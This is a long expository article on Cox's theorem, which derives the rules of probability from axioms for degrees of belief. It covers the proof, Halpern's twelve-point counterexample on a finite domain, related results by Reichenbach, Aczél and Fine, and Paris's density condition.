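# Objections to Cox's theorem: hidden assumptions, counterexamples and weaker axioms

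## What Cox's theorem says and how its proof runs

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability theory, published in 1946 by the Johns Hopkins physicist Richard Threlkeld Cox. According to the theorem, if a person or machine grades beliefs with numbers, and those numbers follow two modest rules, one for "not" and one for "and", then they are ordinary probabilities, possibly on a different scale.

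Statisticians who treat a probability as a long-run frequency can easily explain its arithmetic, because frequencies are ratios of counts, and counts add. A degree of belief is not a count, so a sceptic may ask why it should add in the same way. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) presents Cox's theorem as the reply available to Bayesians, who use probabilities for degrees of belief as well as for frequencies.

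### The problem Cox set himself

Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, began with a box that holds two white balls and one black. Everybody agrees that a blindfolded person draws white with probability 2/3. The frequency school takes this number to describe a vast collection of such draws, which Cox called an ensemble, while the other school takes it to measure how reasonable it is to expect white on this one draw.

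Cox objected to the frequency interpretation of probability because people reason by the same rules where no ensemble exists. He arranged four cases in a series: the number of heads in a run of coin tosses, the mechanical equivalent of heat, the fine-structure constant of quantum physics, and the smallest number of cubes that is enough to add up to every sufficiently large whole number. Calculations up to a million had made some answers to the last question much more likely than others, even though the answer is a fixed number that doesn't vary from trial to trial.

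Cox was persuaded by John Maynard Keynes's proposal that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a conclusion. But Keynes took the rules of probability as axioms, and to Cox this was as if Euclid had put Pythagoras's theorem among the postulates of plane geometry. Cox wanted to derive the rules from "two quite primitive notions" that "appeal rather immediately to common sense".

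### Events, conditions and the two rules

An event is a set of possible outcomes. For one roll of a die, "at most 4" is the set {1, 2, 3, 4} and "even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The event "V and V'" contains the outcomes that V and V' share, and "not V" contains every outcome outside V. To condition on an event U is to suppose that U has happened and to disregard the outcomes outside it. (Cox wrote about propositions, which for present purposes come to the same thing: each proposition corresponds to the set of outcomes that make it true.)

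A plausibility function, Bel, takes two events V and U and returns a real number, Bel(V|U), for how believable V is to someone who knows U. A higher number means more belief. The event U must contain at least one outcome, since nobody can sensibly suppose a contradiction. Nothing else is assumed about Bel at the outset, so its values need not lie between 0 and 1 or sum to a fixed total.

The negation rule makes the plausibility of "not V" depend on that of V and on nothing else:

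Bel(not V|U) = S(Bel(V|U)).

The negation function S is the same for all events. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), Cox argued that every school could accept this rule, because any argument that makes an inference more probable makes its contradictory less probable.

The conjunction rule concerns "V and V'". Its plausibility depends on two numbers, the plausibility of V and the plausibility of V' once V is granted:

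Bel(V and V'|U) = F(Bel(V'|V and U), Bel(V|U)).

The function F is the conjunction function. Cox's book illustrates it with Sir John Maundeville's claim in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To assess the claim, we first ask how likely it is that Maundeville wrote from recollection and not from fancy. If he did, we ask how likely it is that his memory was reliable, and if it was, how likely it is that he or his informants had correctly identified the Ark from so far away. Each question assumes a favourable answer to the one before, and the rule for "and" has the same structure. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who helped popularise the theorem, defended the choice of inputs by arguing that V' bears on the conjunction only if V is true, though writers on the theorem have considered other choices.

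### What "isomorphic to a probability" means

Cox's theorem shows that Bel is isomorphic to a probability, meaning that some continuous one-to-one change of scale turns its values into probabilities. Cox did not try to prove that Bel is itself a probability, and no argument could, because a scale is partly a matter of convention. He compared this to the steepness of a staircase, which a builder may give as an angle or as the ratio of rise to run.

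Betting odds are the most familiar example. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails, so that a probability p corresponds to odds p/(1 − p), and odds x correspond to a probability x/(1 + x). Someone who thinks only in odds neither multiplies for "and" nor subtracts from 1 for "not". On that scale the two functions are

F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y) and S(x) = 1/x.

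We can check these formulas with a fair die. "At most 4" is true on four faces and false on two, so its odds are 2. Given "at most 4", "even" is true on two faces and false on two, so its odds are 1. Both are true on 2 and 4 and at least one is false on the other four faces, so their joint odds are 1/2, which agrees with F(1, 2) = 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 1/2. The negation of "at most 4" is "5 or 6", which is true on two faces and false on four. Its odds are therefore 1/2, equal to S(2).

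The formulas look different from the textbook rules, but someone who uses them agrees with the probabilist about every comparison and inference. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, give two more examples of changed scales, a root of the probability and its logarithm. The table shows a square-root version and the logarithm alongside the other two scales.

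| Scale | Value of "at most 4" | F(x, y) | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2/3 | xy | 1 − x |
| Odds | 2 | xy/(1 + x + y) | 1/x |
| Square root of probability | 0.816 | xy | √(1 − x²) |
| Logarithm of probability | −0.405 | x + y | ln(1 − eˣ) |

An event that is certain has infinite odds, and an impossible event has the value minus infinity on the logarithmic scale. These infinities are only a minor inconvenience because, as Van Horn notes, a function such as the arctangent maps any such scale into a finite interval.

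### From grouping to multiplication

The proof starts from the trivial logical fact that "(A and B) and C" is the same event as "A and (B and C)". The conjunction rule must therefore give the same number whichever pair one combines first.

To see what follows, take four nested events, with U4 inside U3, U3 inside U2 and U2 inside U1, and write

x = Bel(U4|U3), y = Bel(U3|U2), z = Bel(U2|U1).

Suppose someone wants the plausibility of U4 given U1. One way is to work from the outside in. Combining y and z gives F(y, z) for U3 given U1, and bringing in x then gives F(x, F(y, z)). Another way is to combine x and y first, which gives F(x, y) for U4 given U2, and to bring in z afterwards, for F(F(x, y), z). Both expressions are the plausibility of the same event on the same condition, so

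F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation. On the die, let U1 be any roll, U2 "at most 4", U3 "2 or 4" and U4 "2". In odds, x = 1, y = 1 and z = 2. The first way gives F(1, 2) = 1/2 and then F(1, 1/2) = 1/5. The second gives F(1, 1) = 1/3 and then F(1/3, 2) = 1/5. Both results match the odds of rolling a 2, which are one face against five.

The associativity equation determines F almost completely. To see why, take a plausibility t strictly between impossibility and certainty, and form F(t, t), then F(F(t, t), t), and so on. Because brackets do not matter, "n copies of t" has a single value, and combining m copies with n copies gives m + n copies. So if we label each value by its number of copies, F adds the labels.

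A fair coin illustrates this on the odds scale. The odds of one, two, three and four heads in a row are 1, 1/3, 1/7 and 1/15. Combining three heads with two gives F(1/7, 1/3) = 1/31, the odds of five heads. To reach values between these, we find a u with F(u, u) = t, which counts as half a copy of t, and keep halving. If F is continuous and strictly increasing, the labels fill the whole scale. Taking exponentials turns addition into multiplication, which gives a new scale on which F is multiplication. Van Horn gets the additive scale from a theorem of János Aczél, which provides one for any associative F that is continuous and strictly increasing in both inputs.

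Cox himself used calculus. In outline, the argument in his book runs as follows. Write F1 and F2 for the derivatives of F with respect to its first and second input, and G for the ratio F2/F1. Differentiating the associativity equation in x and in y, and dividing one result by the other, gives

G(x, F(y, z)) F1(y, z) = G(x, y).

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives a companion equation:

G(x, F(y, z)) F2(y, z) = G(x, y) G(y, z).

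Now differentiate the first of these in z and the second in y. The left-hand sides become identical. The right-hand side of the first contains no z, so its derivative is zero, and the product G(x, y) G(y, z) therefore cannot change with y. That happens only if G(u, v) = aH(u)/H(v), for some function H of a single variable and some constant a. (This is the step that uses second derivatives of F.) Putting this form of G back and integrating gives

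C f(F(y, z)) = f(y) f(z)^a,

where C is a constant and the logarithm of f is the integral of 1/H. A last substitution into the associativity equation forces a = 1. On the changed scale f, then, F is multiplication apart from a constant.

On the odds scale, for example, G(u, v) = u(1 + u)/(v(1 + v)), so H(u) = u(1 + u) and a is already 1. The integral of 1/H is ln(u/(1 + u)), hence f(u) = u/(1 + u). This is the formula for turning odds into probabilities, derived here from F alone.

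The constant C is the value of certainty. If V' is the same event as V, the conjunction rule on the new scale reads C f(v) = f(certainty) f(v), where v is the plausibility of V, and so C = f(certainty). Dividing every value by C sets certainty to 1. Writing w for the plausibilities on this scale, one has the product rule:

w(V and V'|U) = w(V'|V and U) × w(V|U).

Cox stressed that the choice of f is a convention. One could equally well choose a scale on which plausibilities add instead of multiply. He compared the relation between the additive and multiplicative scales to that between entropy and thermodynamic probability in statistical mechanics.

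### From negation to the sum rule

The product rule does not fix the scale completely. If w obeys it, so does any power of w, because (ab)^r = a^r b^r. In the table above, the probability scale and the square-root scale have the same F and differ only in S. The rest of the proof determines S and fixes the power.

From here on, S is the negation function on the scale w. Two facts of logic constrain it. The first is that "not not V" is V, so applying S twice must return the starting value, S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this, including 1 − x and √(1 − x²).

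The more demanding constraint comes from calculating the plausibility of the event "U2 but not U3" in two ways, where U3 is inside U2 and U2 is inside U1. The calculations use y = w(U2|U1) and x = w(U3|U1).

By the product rule, w(U3|U2) = x/y. Its negation, given U2, therefore has the value S(x/y), and the event has plausibility y S(x/y).

Alternatively, start from "not U3", whose plausibility is S(x). Everything outside U2 is also outside U3, so "not U2" lies wholly within "not U3", and its plausibility given "not U3" is S(y)/S(x). What remains of "not U3" is exactly "U2 but not U3". Its plausibility given "not U3" is then S(S(y)/S(x)), and multiplying by S(x) gives the plausibility sought. Equating the two results,

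y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

With the same die, y = 2/3 for "at most 4" and x = 1/3 for "2 or 4". The first calculation gives "1 or 3" a value of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In the second, "neither 2 nor 4" has the value 2/3, and "5 or 6" makes up half of it, which leaves 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for "1 or 3".

In the book Cox worked with an equivalent, more symmetrical form of this equation. He differentiated it with respect to each variable and then both, and eliminated variables until a certain expression in one quantity equalled the same expression in another, independent quantity. Two independent quantities can give equal results throughout only if the expression is a constant. Calling the constant c, he obtained a differential equation for S:

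x S''(x) S(x) = c (x S'(x) − S(x)) S'(x).

Integrating it twice, and using S(S(x)) = x to settle the constants, gives

x^r + S(x)^r = 1, with r = 1 − c.

Negation is subtraction from 1 on the scale w^r, though not necessarily on w. Defining P(V|U) as w(V|U)^r therefore gives the sum rule, P(V|U) + P(not V|U) = 1, and preserves the product rule. Cox called this final change of power a matter of convenience.

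Van Horn finds the power r more directly. If a proposition is exactly as believable as its denial, negation leaves its value unchanged, and r must be the power that turns this value into 1/2. On the square-root scale this value is 1/√2, and squaring it gives 1/2, so r = 2.

The familiar rule for "or" needs no new assumption. The event "V or V'" fails exactly when "not V" and "not V'" both hold, and applying the two rules to that conjunction gives

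P(V or V'|U) = P(V|U) + P(V'|U) − P(V and V'|U).

For "at most 4" and "even" this is 4/6 + 3/6 − 2/6, or 5/6, and 5 is the only face left out. The rules relate probabilities to one another but assign numbers only to certainty and impossibility. As Podobnik and Živko emphasise, the theorem does not determine what probability a reasoner should start from.

### What Cox assumed

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), remarked that Cox never collects his assumptions in any one place, which makes it hard to tell exactly what he thought his proof needed. Drawn together from the 1946 paper, the book and Halpern's reconstruction, the stated ones are these:

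- Plausibilities are real numbers.
- The functions S and F exist, so that the negation and conjunction rules hold throughout.
- F is twice differentiable, with continuous second derivatives.
- S is twice differentiable.
- The associativity equation and the symmetrical equation for S hold for arbitrary numbers, although the argument from nested events proves associativity only for values that occur together along such a chain, a gap that Halpern's counterexample on a finite domain exploits.

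Van Horn points out that Cox also assumes, without stating it, that S and F are strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The argument in the appendix to the 1946 paper fails otherwise.

Cox claimed less than his successors in one respect. In Halpern's version of the theorem, Bel assigns a number to every pair of events in which the conditioning event is possible. Cox warned in 1946 against supposing that any two propositions are related in this way. He thought, for example, that there was no reasonable connection for a number to measure between Caesar's having invaded Britain and tomorrow's being warmer than today.

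### What people have claimed for it

Cox wanted to justify the rules of probability without relying on ensembles, so that a physicist estimating a constant could use them as legitimately as a gambler. If his assumptions hold, the proof achieves this.

Jaynes went further in his draft chapter *The Quantitative Rules* (1994). He started from three requirements: real numbers for plausibilities, qualitative agreement with common sense, and consistency. He called working out their consequences "a matter of straightforward mathematics" and concluded that the rules of probability are the "unique consistent rules" for inference of any kind, with frequencies as one application among others. According to Van Horn, Jaynes based his whole approach to inference on Cox's theorem and the requirement that plausibilities respect ordinary logic. He rejected any result he could not derive from these, and accepted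 results about continuous quantities only as well-defined limits of finite ones.

Cox's proof supports the claim that any set of rules for handling real-valued degrees of belief must break at least one of his conditions if no change of scale makes it match the product and sum rules. Podobnik and Živko state a stronger version, in which any such set of rules is inconsistent. Some of Cox's conditions do express consistency, such as the demand that two ways of grouping three events give the same answer. But the requirement that F be twice differentiable does not, so a kink in F does not by itself mean that a reasoner has contradicted herself.

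The strong reading has still been influential. In 1988, when artificial-intelligence researchers were weighing several rival calculi of uncertainty, Peter Cheeseman, who worked in the field, called Cox's result the strongest argument for using standard probability theory. In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) adopts Jaynes's view that probability extends logic to incomplete information, and uses it to argue that Hume's problem of induction dissolves.

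In engineering, Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* that Cox proved probability to be the "unique and only consistent extension of logic" to partly believed statements, up to the choice of a power. They say this holds "under certain natural assumptions" and list three in a footnote: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system reduces to classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of inference give identical results. The list omits the smoothness of F and S and the requirement that the equations hold for arbitrary numbers.

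## Halpern's counterexample on a finite domain

Cox's argument from nested events proves the associativity equation, F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), only for values that occur together along a chain of such events. His proof then differentiates the equation, which requires it to hold for every triple of numbers, with x, y and z each free to vary continuously. Joseph Halpern showed that the theorem can fail because of this gap. His 1996 conference paper *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, expanded for a journal in 1999, constructs a plausibility function on twelve outcomes that obeys both of Cox's rules but is not isomorphic to a probability.

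### Constrained triples

Call x, y, z a constrained triple if there are events U1, U2, U3 and U4, each inside the one before and with at least one outcome in U3, such that

x = Bel(U4|U3), y = Bel(U3|U2), z = Bel(U2|U1).

Similarly, x and y form a constrained pair if they are the successive plausibilities along a chain of three nested events. The conjunction rule fixes F at every constrained pair and forces F to satisfy the associativity equation at every constrained triple, but it does not restrict F anywhere else. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, therefore prove associativity as a lemma about constrained triples and use a separate axiom to extend it to the remaining triples.

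Even a fair die leaves out very ordinary triples. Let x, y and z all be 1/2. To realise them, someone would need one face inside a set of two, inside a set of four, inside a set of eight, and a die has only six faces. The pair (1/2, 1/2) is constrained, because one face lies inside two and two inside four, so F(1/2, 1/2) must be 1/4. But the associativity equation for the triple then compares F(1/2, 1/4) with F(1/4, 1/2), and no events on the die determine either of these. (The first would need half of a single face.)

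The gap is harmless here because the die leaves both values open, so one can set both to 1/8 and keep using multiplication. A conflict requires an unconstrained triple and other events in the domain that fix the two sides of the equation at different numbers.

The logician Jeff Paris was the first to notice a potential problem with Cox's proof. In his 1994 book *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion*, he wrote that it is "not, perhaps, as rigorous as some pedants might prefer". He gave a rigorous proof of his own, which assumes a density condition that no finite domain can satisfy. Paris did not say what would go wrong without this condition, and Halpern later answered that question.

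### The same leap in Reichenbach's proof

Halpern explained the gap through an earlier and simpler proof by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose *Theory of Probability* appeared in German in 1935 and in English in 1949. Reichenbach assumed more than Cox did. In his system plausibilities lie between 0 and 1, Bel(V|U) is 1 whenever U lies inside V, and the conjunction rule holds with a differentiable F. He also assumed that plausibilities add for events that exclude each other. (Reichenbach remarked that he could manage without differentiability, though with a longer proof.)

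Let V1 and V2 be events that exclude each other, and write

x = Bel(V1|V and U), y = Bel(V2|V and U), z = Bel(V|U).

The event "V, and either V1 or V2" has a plausibility given U that one can compute in two ways. Given V and U, the plausibility of "V1 or V2" is x + y, so the conjunction rule yields F(x + y, z). But the event also splits into "V and V1" and "V and V2", which exclude each other and have plausibilities F(x, z) and F(y, z). Therefore

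F(x, z) + F(y, z) = F(x + y, z).

For the die, let V be the event that the roll is at most 4, V1 the event that it is 1, and V2 the event that it is 2 or 3. Then x = 1/4, y = 1/2 and z = 2/3, and the equation becomes 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.

The rest takes a few lines. Setting x = 0 gives F(0, z) = 0. Rearranging the equation and dividing by y gives

(F(x + y, z) − F(x, z)) / y = F(y, z) / y.

As y shrinks towards 0, the left side becomes the slope of F in its first input at x, while the right side does not contain x. The slope is therefore the same at every x, so F(x, z) = h(z)x for some function h. Since "V and V" is V, F(1, z) = z, so h(z) = z and F(x, z) = xz.

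The argument fails when it lets y shrink. On the die, z = 2/3 arises only from four faces out of six or two out of three, so the smallest positive y that goes with it is 1/4. The limit needs smaller values of y, which no events on the die give together with z = 2/3. Reichenbach had established his equation for plausibilities that occur together, but then used it for all numbers with x + y at most 1 without mentioning the change.

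János Aczél, whose theorem on associative functions Van Horn uses, published a Cox-style theorem in 1966 that relies on a similar step. He assumed that Bel takes every value in some interval, and that a continuous, strictly increasing function G gives the plausibility of "V or V'" from those of V and V' when they are mutually exclusive. He assumed nothing about F. His proof needed G to be associative for all numbers, and Halpern doubted that his assumptions guaranteed this. Aczél acknowledged the problem, and his 1975 book with Z. Daróczy uses a stronger requirement instead.

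Cox stated in 1946 that he was assuming the equation for all values, as Paul Snow pointed out and Halpern conceded, so *The Cox Theorem* (2006) is too harsh in saying that he made "a logical mistake" at this step. The criticism is fair for the many later writers who presented associativity as a consequence of the conjunction rule alone.

### Twelve points and their weights

The outcomes are numbered 1 to 12 and sorted into four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and the weights differ enormously in scale between groups. They define an ordinary probability Pr, in which Pr(V|U) is the total weight of the outcomes in both V and U divided by the total weight of U. The last three columns of the table give Pr along the chain inside each group, which runs from the first outcome to the first two to all three.

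| Points | Weights | First point, given first two | First two, given all three | First point, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19 |

So far this is a probability, and in every row the third column times the fourth equals the fifth. Some values are repeated deliberately. For example, 3/5 appears in the first and last rows, and 5/19, the product in the second row, is a factor in the fourth.

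Halpern then changed the probability very slightly, using a tiny positive number δ. When the condition U contains all three of the points 10, 11 and 12, point 10 has weight (3 − δ) × 10¹⁸ and point 11 has weight (2 + δ) × 10¹⁸. Otherwise the original weights apply. The resulting plausibility function is called Bel₀. The change doesn't affect the total weight of any U, so for any fixed condition Bel₀ is still a probability distribution.

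The only number in the table that changes is the plausibility of point 10 given {10, 11, 12}, which is now (3 − δ)/19. The plausibility of {10, 11} given {10, 11, 12} is still 5/19, because point 11 gains what point 10 loses. The plausibility of point 10 given {10, 11} is still 3/5, because that condition does not include point 12.

Halpern required δ to be small enough that whenever one conditional event is strictly more probable than another under Pr, its value under Bel₀ is also higher. Pr takes only finitely many values on a twelve-point domain, so every sufficiently small δ works. For example, δ = 10⁻³⁸ is safe. The weights are whole numbers with a total of about 1.9 × 10¹⁹, so two different values of Pr are at least 2.7 × 10⁻³⁹ apart. The shift moves a value by at most δ/19, which is too little to close that gap.

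### The contradiction

Suppose that some F satisfies the conjunction rule for Bel₀ and is associative. Each row of the table is a chain of three nested events, so each row fixes one value of F:

- F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11
- F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19
- F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19
- F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

Now take x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. Combining y and z first gives

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

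Combining x and y first gives

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

Associativity would make the two results equal, but they differ by δ/19. So no associative F, however irregular, satisfies the conjunction rule for Bel₀.

This does not contradict Cox's argument from nested events. Points 1 to 3 constrain the pair (3/5, 5/11), and points 4 to 6 constrain (5/11, 11/19). But no chain of four events in the domain has 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 as its successive plausibilities, so the triple is not constrained and the rule does not require the equation to hold there.

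### Why no change of scale helps

Since Cox's theorem allows a change of scale, one might hope that stretching the numbers would absorb the discrepancy. Let g be any change of scale that makes the product rule true, and write

a = g(3/5), b = g(5/11), c = g(11/19).

The first row of the table then gives g(3/11) = ab, and the second gives g(5/19) = bc. From the third row, g(3/19) = g(3/11) × c = abc. From the fourth,

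g((3 − δ)/19) = g(3/5) × g(5/19) = a × bc = abc.

So g sends 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 to the same number, which is impossible because a change of scale has to be one-to-one. Halpern argued more generally that if such a g existed, the function that rescales both inputs, multiplies them and scales the result back would be associative and satisfy the conjunction rule. He had just proved that no such function exists.

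The argument does not require g to be continuous or strictly increasing, or the rescaled values to add up like probabilities. The example therefore rules out even a weaker kind of isomorphism than the one Cox wanted to establish.

### Why Cox's rules still hold

The counterexample works only if Bel₀ satisfies all of Cox's rules. For each fixed condition Bel₀ is a probability distribution, so it satisfies the negation rule with S(x) = 1 − x, and the plausibilities of mutually exclusive events add. Addition therefore serves as the function G that Aczél and Reichenbach wanted.

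Nearly all the work is in checking the conjunction rule. The first step is to show that F exists, which requires that two chains of events with the same pair of inputs always have the same output. The disturbance affects the output for the pair (3/5, 5/19). The value 5/19 is also the plausibility of point 4 given {4, 5, 6}. If some event inside point 4 had plausibility 3/5 given point 4, the conjunction rule would require an output of 3/19 for the same pair, and the example would fail. But point 4 is a single outcome, so the only events inside it are itself and the impossible event, and neither has plausibility 3/5.

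The huge differences in scale keep such coincidences rare. When a condition mixes points from several groups, the heaviest group dominates, and every plausibility is within 0.002 of one that occurs inside that group alone. Halpern could therefore check the possible coincidences case by case. He proved that chains with equal inputs always have equal outputs, and that raising one input without lowering the other raises the output, unless one of the inputs is 0.

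This fixes the values of F at finitely many points of the unit square, all in increasing order. One can then extend F to the rest of the square with a smooth surface through those points. Halpern's F is infinitely differentiable, whereas Cox asked for two derivatives, and it is strictly increasing in both inputs except where one of them is 0. It is also symmetric, F(x, y) = F(y, x), and satisfies F(x, 1) = x and F(x, 0) = 0.

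Because of these properties, no condition of smoothness or strict increase excludes Bel₀. Cox's smoothness assumption does exclude an earlier example, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described in 1990. Their plausibility function, also on a finite domain, is not isomorphic to a probability, but it uses the min rule, and min has a kink.

Bel₀ also satisfies all of Reichenbach's assumptions, and his proof fails where he concludes that F(x, z) must be linear in x. When z = 5/19, the plausibility of {10, 11} given {10, 11, 12}, point 10 contributes F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 and point 11 contributes F(2/5, 5/19) = (2 + δ)/19. Their sum is 5/19, which equals F(1, 5/19), as his equation requires. The equation applies to so few values of x on this domain that a slightly nonlinear function also satisfies it.

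Halpern listed three theorems from the artificial-intelligence literature of the 1980s to which the same example is a counterexample: one by David Heckerman, one by Eric Horvitz, Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz, and one by Romas Aleliunas. Horvitz and his colleagues had used theirs as a basis for comparing probability with its alternatives.

### Fine's theorem on comparative probability

In *Theories of Probability* (1973), Terrence Fine studied an ordering of conditional events, made up of statements of the form "V given U is at least as probable as V' given U'". He asked when such an ordering comes from a numerical function P that has a conjunction rule.

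Fine requires, among other things, that any two conditional events be comparable and that the comparisons be transitive. A technical condition, which every finite domain meets, keeps the ordering from being too complicated for real numbers to represent. The ordering must also respect conjunction: if V2 given V1 is more probable than U2 given U1, and V3 given "V2 and V1" is more probable than U3 given "U2 and U1", then "V3 and V2" given V1 is more probable than "U3 and U2" given U1. Variants of this last condition cover ties and swapped inputs. Fine claimed that, under the other conditions, the ordering respects conjunction if and only if there is a P that matches the ordering and an F that is increasing, symmetric and associative.

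Halpern ordered conditional events by their values under Bel₀. This ordering meets Fine's requirements. Because the values are numbers, any two conditional events are comparable and the order is transitive. The condition on conjunction holds because he showed that F is increasing.

Let P be any function that matches the ordering. Its values may differ from those of Bel₀, but it must give equal numbers to conditional events that tie. Point 1 given {1, 2} ties with point 10 given {10, 11}, so P gives both the same number, and the same holds for the other repeated values in the table. If P had an associative F, the two groupings would again have to agree, so point 7 given {7, 8, 9} and point 10 given {10, 11, 12} would be equally probable. But the ordering puts the first strictly above the second, so no matching P has an associative F, and this part of Fine's theorem is false.

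Fine's formulation requires the intersection of any two conditioning events to be a conditioning event too, so {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} cannot both be conditioning events. Halpern observed that this is too strict for a notion that is supposed to generalise probability, and in 1995 Fine suggested to him that it would be better to forbid only conditioning on events that are as improbable as the impossible event. The twelve-point example refutes the theorem with this weaker restriction.

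For the original form, Halpern sketched a variant with a thirteenth point, of weight 10⁻⁵, that belongs to every condition. To compensate, he subtracted 10⁻⁵ from the weights of points 3, 6, 9 and 12. The sketch does not quite work, because the argument needs the first ratio in the table to equal its counterpart in the last group. With the new point added to both sets, the first ratio becomes 3.00001/5.00001, while its counterpart stays almost exactly 3/5. Subtracting the weight from points 1, 4, 7 and 10 instead restores all the ties.

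Such errors have lasted for years elsewhere too. In 1981 Jean-Claude Falmagne described a similar misuse of a functional equation in a model of how people choose, and said he knew of at least two more in the psychological literature. In a related case, the philosopher Patrick Suppes stated without proof in 1974 that a particular coarse grading of events, into "certain", "more likely than not" and so on, always has a matching probability. *The Measurable Majority* (2026) contains an example that satisfies all of Suppes's axioms but has no matching probability.

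### How much the example matters

With these weights, the disturbance in Bel₀ has to be extremely small. Under Pr, the event {2, 10} given {1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12} has probability (3 × 10¹⁸ + 2)/(19 × 10¹⁸ + 11), which is slightly more than 3/19, the probability of point 7 given {7, 8, 9}. For Bel₀ to preserve that order, δ must be less than about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Every plausibility in the example is therefore within about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ of an ordinary probability, a difference too small for any measurement of a person's beliefs to detect.

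Halpern conjectured, without proof, that this is typical and that all functions satisfying Cox's assumptions on finite domains are in some sense "close" to a function that is isomorphic to a probability. He said he was unsure how to define closeness or whether this class of functions would be of much practical interest.

If the conjecture is true under a reasonable definition, it would preserve much of what people wanted from Cox's theorem. Cheeseman and others cited the theorem against calculi whose answers differ noticeably from those of probability. For that purpose, a proof that Cox's rules force a calculus to be very close to probability would be nearly as useful as the exact theorem. It would be less useful to Jaynes, who wanted the rules of probability to be the only consistent ones.

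Bel₀ is also odd in a way that Cox's rules do not rule out. Someone who knows only that the outcome is 10, 11 or 12 weighs 10 against 11 in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ. If she then learns that the outcome is not 12, the ratio becomes 3 to 2, even though this information should not affect how 10 compares with 11.

Arnborg and Sjödin's *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) contrasts Cox's approach with Bruno de Finetti's, in which beliefs set the prices of bets and are incoherent if a gambler can combine the bets into a certain profit. Suppose a bookmaker who knows that the outcome is 10, 11 or 12 uses Bel₀ to set her prices. A gambler buys a ticket from her for (3 − δ)/19 dollars that pays $1 if the outcome is 10. He then sells her two tickets. The first costs 3/5 of a dollar and pays $1 on 10, but he refunds the price if the outcome is 12. The second costs 3/19 of a dollar and pays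 3/5 of a dollar on 10 or 11. He makes δ/19 dollars whatever the outcome.

The gambler now holds 3/5 + δ/19 dollars. If the outcome is 10, the two $1 tickets cancel and he pays out 3/5. If it is 11, he pays 3/5 on the last ticket, and if it is 12, he returns the 3/5 he took for the second. In every case he keeps a profit of δ/19, though he would have to multiply the stakes by more than 10¹⁷ to make one cent. The betting argument thus excludes the example by a margin exactly equal to its departure from probability, but it relies on money, which Cox had kept out of his derivation.

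Halpern did not think the example was an argument against using probability, which he said had many other justifications. In a mailing-list post of May 1999 he described himself as "a fan of probability" who did not find Cox-style arguments convincing, and he complained that people who rely on them rarely list all their assumptions. In a post four days earlier, he had claimed only that a certain collection of assumptions, at least as strong as those in many published proofs, does not force a notion of belief to be isomorphic to a probability.

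That still leaves the theorem without its main attraction, that two rules and a little smoothness seemed to be enough to derive probability. Halpern stressed that finite domains arguably matter most in artificial intelligence. A medical program with a fixed list of diseases and symptoms has a finite domain, as does the die example.

The argument depends on ties, so forbidding them might save the theorem. Nir Friedman conjectured that Cox's result would hold on a finite domain if no two different pairs of nested events had the same plausibility, leaving aside impossible and certain cases. Halpern replied that the condition, even if it is sufficient, is far too strict. It would exclude a fair die, whose faces are all equally plausible.

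Another option is to require that F be associative for all numbers. Arnborg and Sjödin consider how someone concerned with only a few events could defend this requirement. The defender would have to either argue that no sensible person would deny it, which Arnborg and Sjödin think is difficult, or find an argument that goes beyond the finite example. Van Horn takes the second course and doubts that a system of reasoning fit for only one domain is worth having. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026), however, still treats it as a problem that the usual repair, Paris's density condition, excludes even a single coin toss.

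## The missing assumption: dense values or equations for all numbers

When Halpern came back to the subject in December 1999, he knew of only one rigorous proof of Cox's theorem with all its hypotheses in plain view, and it was Paris's. Paris kept the conjunction and negation rules and added five conditions, which Halpern set out in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*:

1. Every plausibility lies between 0 and 1.
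2. Whatever U is, the impossible event has plausibility 0 given U, and U has plausibility 1 given itself.
3. S is decreasing.
4. F is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in each input as long as neither input is 0.
5. For any numbers α, β and γ between 0 and 1, and any margin ε > 0, there are events U1, U2, U3 and U4, each inside the one before and with at least one outcome in U3, such that Bel(U4|U3) is within ε of α, Bel(U3|U2) is within ε of β, and Bel(U2|U1) is within ε of γ.

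From these conditions, Paris proved that Bel is isomorphic to a probability. Any other interval would work as well as 0 to 1. Halpern also had little objection to conditions 3 and 4, which Cox had argued for. The twelve-point example satisfies the first four conditions, so only the fifth, the density condition, can exclude it. According to Halpern, Paris himself did not find that condition very appealing.

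### How density closes the gap

The conjunction rule guarantees the associativity equation only at constrained triples. For any other triple x, y, z, the density condition supplies a sequence of constrained triples that converges to it. The equation holds exactly at each triple in the sequence, and because F is continuous, its two sides converge to F(x, F(y, z)) and F(F(x, y), z). These limits must be equal, so the equation also holds at x, y, z, even if no events have those plausibilities. Without continuity, F could satisfy the equation at every constrained triple and still violate it at others.

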